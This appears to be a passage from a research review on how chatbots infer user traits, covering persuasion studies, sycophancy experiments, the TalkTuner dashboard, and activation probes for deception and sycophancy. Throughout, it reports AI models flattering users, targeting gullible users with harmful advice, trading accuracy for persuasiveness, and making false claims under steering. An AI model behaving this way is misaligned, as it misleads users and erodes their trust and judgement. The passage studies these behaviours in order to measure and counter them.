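A simulation by Cheng and colleagues suggests that a user model could make a spiral harder to leave by lagging behind changes in what the user wants. Some simulated users sought validation at first and switched halfway to asking for objectivity, stating what they wanted in every message. At the end, the models still scored them 0.39 higher on wanting validation, on a scale from 0 to 1, than users who had asked for objectivity throughout. The difference was smaller, at 0.20, for the opposite switch. If real chatbots behave similarly, a user who starts to have doubts and wants a straight answer may keep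 getting reassurance.

The chatbots in these logs had no evident goal that reassuring users would serve, so most of this behaviour is better described as sycophancy than manipulation.

### How much personalisation adds to persuasion

Another assumption in the con artist's argument is that knowing the listener makes persuasion more effective. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others were trained on this kind of information along with nine demographic and political facts, or used it to choose the most persuasive reply.

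Personalisation increased the change in opinion by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, so personalisation would add about a twentieth to that. Other changes had much larger effects:

| Change | Added effect on opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |
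| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model of what persuades people (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model can therefore mislead people effectively without knowing much about them, by producing many plausible claims.

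These figures limit the argument but don't refute it. The models without personal information still talked with each person for an average of seven turns, and could have inferred a good deal about them. The experiment therefore measures what extra information adds to what the model infers on its own. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and some of that advantage may come from responding to the individual. Researchers would have to suppress the user model during the conversation to measure its contribution. Results on political opinions may also be a poor guide to cases in which a model exploits loneliness or debt.

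Smaller studies since then give mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which used simulated scam emails, people rated the most personalised emails as more convincing and were more likely to say they would click, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. Only the most personalised emails mentioned a coworker, so that detail may account for part of the effect.

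What people say about a message can also differ from how it affects them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

A persuader can therefore do worse with an inaccurate user model than with none, which supports part of the con artist's argument. It also means users would often notice when a language model was guessing about them from stereotypes.

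### What sycophantic answers do to people

Sycophantic answers can do harm even when the model hasn't identified a user's particular weaknesses. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it, and this effect wasn't limited to vulnerable people. Part of the reason may be that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

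Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a person sees some evidence d₀ and settles on a hypothesis h*, drawn from their beliefs p(h | d₀). They tell a chatbot, which responds with an example d₁ chosen to fit h*. If the person treats the example as independent evidence, then averaged over many such people,

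average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

As a group, these users learn nothing, but each becomes more confident in the hypothesis they started with. For example, someone who has seen 2-4-6 might think two rules are equally likely, "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers". They mention the first, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. If that sequence has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the first rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the second, their confidence in the first rises from 50% to 99%. But the sequence isn't evidence for the first rule, because the chatbot chose it based on what they had said.

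Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who had three rounds with a chatbot to discover the rule "all even numbers". Among those who gave a final answer, 29.5% found the rule when the sequences were random, 5.9% when GPT-5.1 chose them without special instructions, and 8.4% when it was told to confirm people's guesses. GPT-5.1's default behaviour also raised people's confidence about as much as deliberate sycophancy did. When the sequences were chosen to contradict people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule. This wasn't significantly more than with confirming sequences, so the advantage of random sequences may not come only from avoiding agreement.

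The chatbot needed only the person's current guess, which the person had typed in. This is a much less detailed user model than a con artist needs.

People also like the answers that mislead them. Participants in the study of personal conflicts trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Batista and Griffiths cite similar results from Rathje and colleagues (2025). After brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot, participants in that study held more extreme views and were more certain of them, but they rated the chatbot's answers as better. Developers who train on such ratings supply the reward that the fourth step requires.

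### The missing link to a user representation

No study seems to have traced manipulation to an identified representation of the user. Williams and colleagues found targeting but didn't examine activations, Jiang and colleagues analysed only text, and Jaipersaud and colleagues read activations from a model that wasn't persuading anyone. Steering what a model assumes about its user changes how much the model flatters them, but nobody has shown that steering changes whether the model exploits them.

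Researchers have produced harmful conversations by changing the model's character rather than its representation of the user. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) combined directions for several traits to create a "Dark" model for studying such conversations. A harmful persona could mistreat every user in the same way, so this method doesn't test whether a model of the user is necessary.

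A direct test could start with a model trained as in the 2024 study. Researchers would find a direction in the model's activations that separates the gameable users from the others, remove it while the model reads the user's message, and check whether the harmful advice stops even though the cue is still in the text. They would then describe gullible users in ways that never appeared in training. The model should target these users too if it represents gullibility, but not if it learned only a trigger. Researchers could also have a sensible user mention a gullible friend, to see whether the model attributes the gullibility to the friend rather than the user.

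## Showing people what the model infers about them

Users can't object to an inference if they don't know the model has made it. In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed a dashboard that would show users these inferences, and they later built one called TalkTuner with Chen and colleagues. TalkTuner is a chat window for Llama-2-Chat with a side panel that shows estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which probes read from the model's activations. Users can change these estimates and see how the model's answer changes.

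### How TalkTuner reads and pins an attribute

Every attribute starts as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the panel shows the most likely class for each one, such as "adult", with a percentage. The percentage comes from the reading probes. Each class has its own probe with weights w, which takes the activation h and computes

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

The probes work independently, so the percentages don't have to add up to 100%. If w·h is 1.4 for "male" and −0.4 for "female", the readings are 80% and 40%. Each percentage measures the probe's confidence, although the panel presents it as the chatbot's.

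Users can also "pin" a class at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. Pinning "male" at 100% steers the model with the control probe for that class, so the 100% is a label for steering of a fixed strength, not a value measured by a probe.

Chen and colleagues used separate directions for reading and pinning because the control probes steered better. For each attribute, they steered the answers to 30 questions toward opposite groups, such as teenagers and older adults. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the intended groups in 93% to 100% of cases with the control probes, and in 80% to 93% with the reading probes. But the panel therefore reads an attribute along one direction and corrects it along another.

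### What users noticed

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner with 19 people, 11 women and 8 men, most of them students or researchers. Each participant asked for a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task in a plain chat window, one with the panel, and one with the panel and its controls.

After six turns, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. All the participants had a degree and at least 17 of them were adults under 35, so a panel that labeled everyone a college-educated adult woman would have done better, at more than 80%. The researchers couldn't check the panel's reading of socioeconomic status because they didn't ask participants about it.

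The panel was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, averaged over all turns. Six women had conversations of more than four turns, and the panel labeled three of them male. One of the three had asked for camping ideas and another had said she owned no dresses. The panel also labeled both of them as having only "some schooling". Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but in other experiments, probes of this kind also leaned toward "male".

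Eight participants were surprised that the model had a picture of them or that it was so accurate, and five found this uncomfortable. Participants still wanted to see this picture (6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7) and to use the controls (6.0), and they were more willing to use TalkTuner again than the plain chatbot. Five said without being asked that they would rather press a button than write a long prompt about themselves.

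The panel could raise or lower participants' trust. Ten participants said that their trust depended on whether the panel described them correctly. The controls also let participants see how the chatbot would treat someone else, and nearly half found answers they considered biased. Three got more detailed answers after pinning their gender to "male". A woman who had the same experience said that "it felt like there was an extra filter over it." When one participant pinned socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

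These comparisons show how steering changes an answer, but the model may treat real users of that kind differently. When the researchers steered toward low status, for example, the chatbot falsely claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii. It might not have said this to a user who merely sounded short of money.

### Displays of the assistant's traits

The TalkTuner study asked people how they felt about the panel, but didn't test whether it helped them understand the chatbot better. Studies of displays that show the assistant's traits have come closer to testing this. In *Neural Transparency*, 80 people wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and sycophancy. Then 42 of them saw a circular chart of trait scores from the model's activations, while the rest saw only definitions of the traits.

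Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty than the scores showed, and less sycophancy. Their predictions still rose and fell with the scores, so they had some idea of what their prompts would do. The size of their errors depends partly on the scale, because the researchers set its ends using the most extreme prompts they could generate.

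People who saw the chart revised their prompts about as often as those who didn't, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. The researchers collected trait predictions only before the chart appeared, so the study can't show whether seeing it improved people's predictions.

People who saw the chart did trust their chatbot more (5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7). This was the only significant difference in ten questionnaire comparisons, and the change in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, so it may be due to chance. If the effect is real, it is a reason for caution, because some of the scores were poor measures. The hallucination score, for example, only weakly followed the level requested in the prompt (R² = 0.34).

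In a follow-up by the same team, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, 246 people talked with a chatbot for ten minutes and then rated six of its traits. Some had a chart based only on the system prompt, some had one that changed after every message, and some had no chart. Ratings were closer to the activation scores with a chart than without one (by 0.36 standard deviations), and closer with the changing chart than with the fixed one (by 0.32). People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, but not more accurate.

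The researchers judged people's accuracy against the same scores that the chart displayed, which weakens this result. One participant ignored the chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative on every turn, so this rating counted as a large error. But if the replies were kind, the participant may have been right and the score wrong. The researchers had checked that the scores rise and fall with the level of empathy requested in a system prompt, but having other people rate the replies would be a better test.

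A more recent interface lets users examine and steer a model's activations themselves. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built it for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B. Users can paste in a conversation to get a score for every token, or compare a steered answer with an unsteered one. Bajwa and Poesio don't report a user study, but their tests of the probes show how such an interface could mislead people:

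- Three of the five deception probes were perfect on new examples of the kind they had trained on (AUC 1.00), but none scored above 0.71 on a set of role-played lies. The conversations that users paste in will often differ from the training data too.
- Steering could change the reading without changing the behaviour. In one test, they steered the model toward "high stakes" while it judged low-stakes conversations. Its judgement moved by more than the whole average gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. But when the model wrote its own replies under the same steering, a judge's rating of how strongly they showed the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10.

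### Wrong labels and unwelcome ones

A panel may show what a user's words reveal rather than what the model uses. A simple word counter was about as accurate as TalkTuner's probes on the role-played conversations, so a panel driven by word counts might have impressed the participants just as much. Some evidence suggests that TalkTuner's panel tracked the model's behaviour. It showed "female" for one man while the chatbot was suggesting dresses, and Chen and colleagues saw several cases where a wrong reading matched the answer. However, the same words could have caused both the reading and the suggestions.

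Showing people the model's answer with and without the inference would be more useful than showing them a percentage. They could see whether the inference changes the answer and decide whether they endorse the difference. This comparison would require steering that changes the answer no more than a real cue does, which nobody has shown for TalkTuner.

The categories can cause problems even when the probes work. TalkTuner has no class for non-binary people, although its separate probes can give low readings for both "male" and "female". One participant pointed out that a poor user might not like having to set their own status to "low".

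Accurate labels can be unwelcome too. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences about themselves. A separate language model had drawn these from their exported chats, so the inferences don't show what ChatGPT represents. People were mostly curious, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Of the inferences that made people uncomfortable, 22 were inaccurate and 15 were accurate. One was inaccurate because the system assumed that a job description the user had pasted in was about the user. Letting people correct mistakes would help with cases like this, but not with facts they would rather keep private.

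### Who else can read the panel

The company that runs a chatbot can also learn from the inferences shown to the user. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) quotes an example from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in which a car dealer's chatbot works out during a friendly conversation how much the buyer is ready to spend. Seven of the TalkTuner participants had privacy concerns, and some mentioned targeted advertising. Monteiro and colleagues found that people's comfort with an inference depended heavily on who used it. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI platform used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user.

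A company can profile users without probes by having a language model read their chats, as Monteiro and colleagues did. But probes cost much less to run, so a company could apply them to every message. A dashboard also makes profiles more reliable if it lets users correct them. A user who changes "middle" to "low" replaces the company's guess about their income with a confirmed fact. A company could reduce the risk of profiling by deleting the readings and corrections when the chat ends, but users would have to trust it to do so.

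### Four responses to an unwanted inference

Showing the inference is only one possible response, and it doesn't change the answer by itself. The alternatives are to let the user correct it, to remove it from the activations, or to tell the model to ignore it:

| Response | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Show it | A reading that reflects what the model uses | The answer stays the same, and a wrong reading misleads or upsets the user |
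| Let the user correct it | A user willing to disclose the truth, and a correction that lasts | Later cues can outweigh it, and other attributes can change too |
| Remove it | Access to the activations, and a direction specific to the attribute | The cue stays in the text, and useful tailoring may disappear |
| Tell the model to ignore it | One sentence in the prompt | The model may not comply, and the user can't easily tell |

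The simplest way for users to correct the model is to state the fact in the chat. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models mostly retain such statements, but that stereotypes can override them. When users told Gemma they were white but talked about things that people associate with another race, the probe predicted that race more often than white. Pinning doesn't depend on the model retaining a statement, but it has side effects. Holmov and colleagues found that steering one attribute often changed the model's answers about others, contrary to Chen and colleagues' assumption that the model represents each attribute independently. A woman who corrects her gender this way could therefore also change the education or income that the model attributes to her.

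Removal has the same problem in some models. When Yan and colleagues removed the direction for race from Qwen3-8B, the share of films associated with the user's age fell by 10.4 percentage points, almost as much as the share associated with race. In Mistral-7B, removing the direction for gender barely changed the share associated with race. The researchers didn't test whether a probe could still read the attribute after the removal, so the information may have remained in the activations even where the films changed.

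Ordinary users of a closed chatbot can tell the model to ignore an attribute. This is the only one of the three alternatives to correction by pinning that they can try without disclosing anything, but it can backfire. In three of six tests on Mistral, the instruction moved the plots of the recommended films slightly closer to what the cued group would get.

The best choice depends on whether the attribute should affect the answer. Removing the attribute makes sense for race in hiring decisions, and it worked well in Karvonen and Marks's study. Correcting a mistaken inference is better for a patient's sex in medical advice. The hardest case is a user who wants the model to stop guessing but doesn't want to say who they are. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried the obvious method, steering the model toward "no information", and it backfired.
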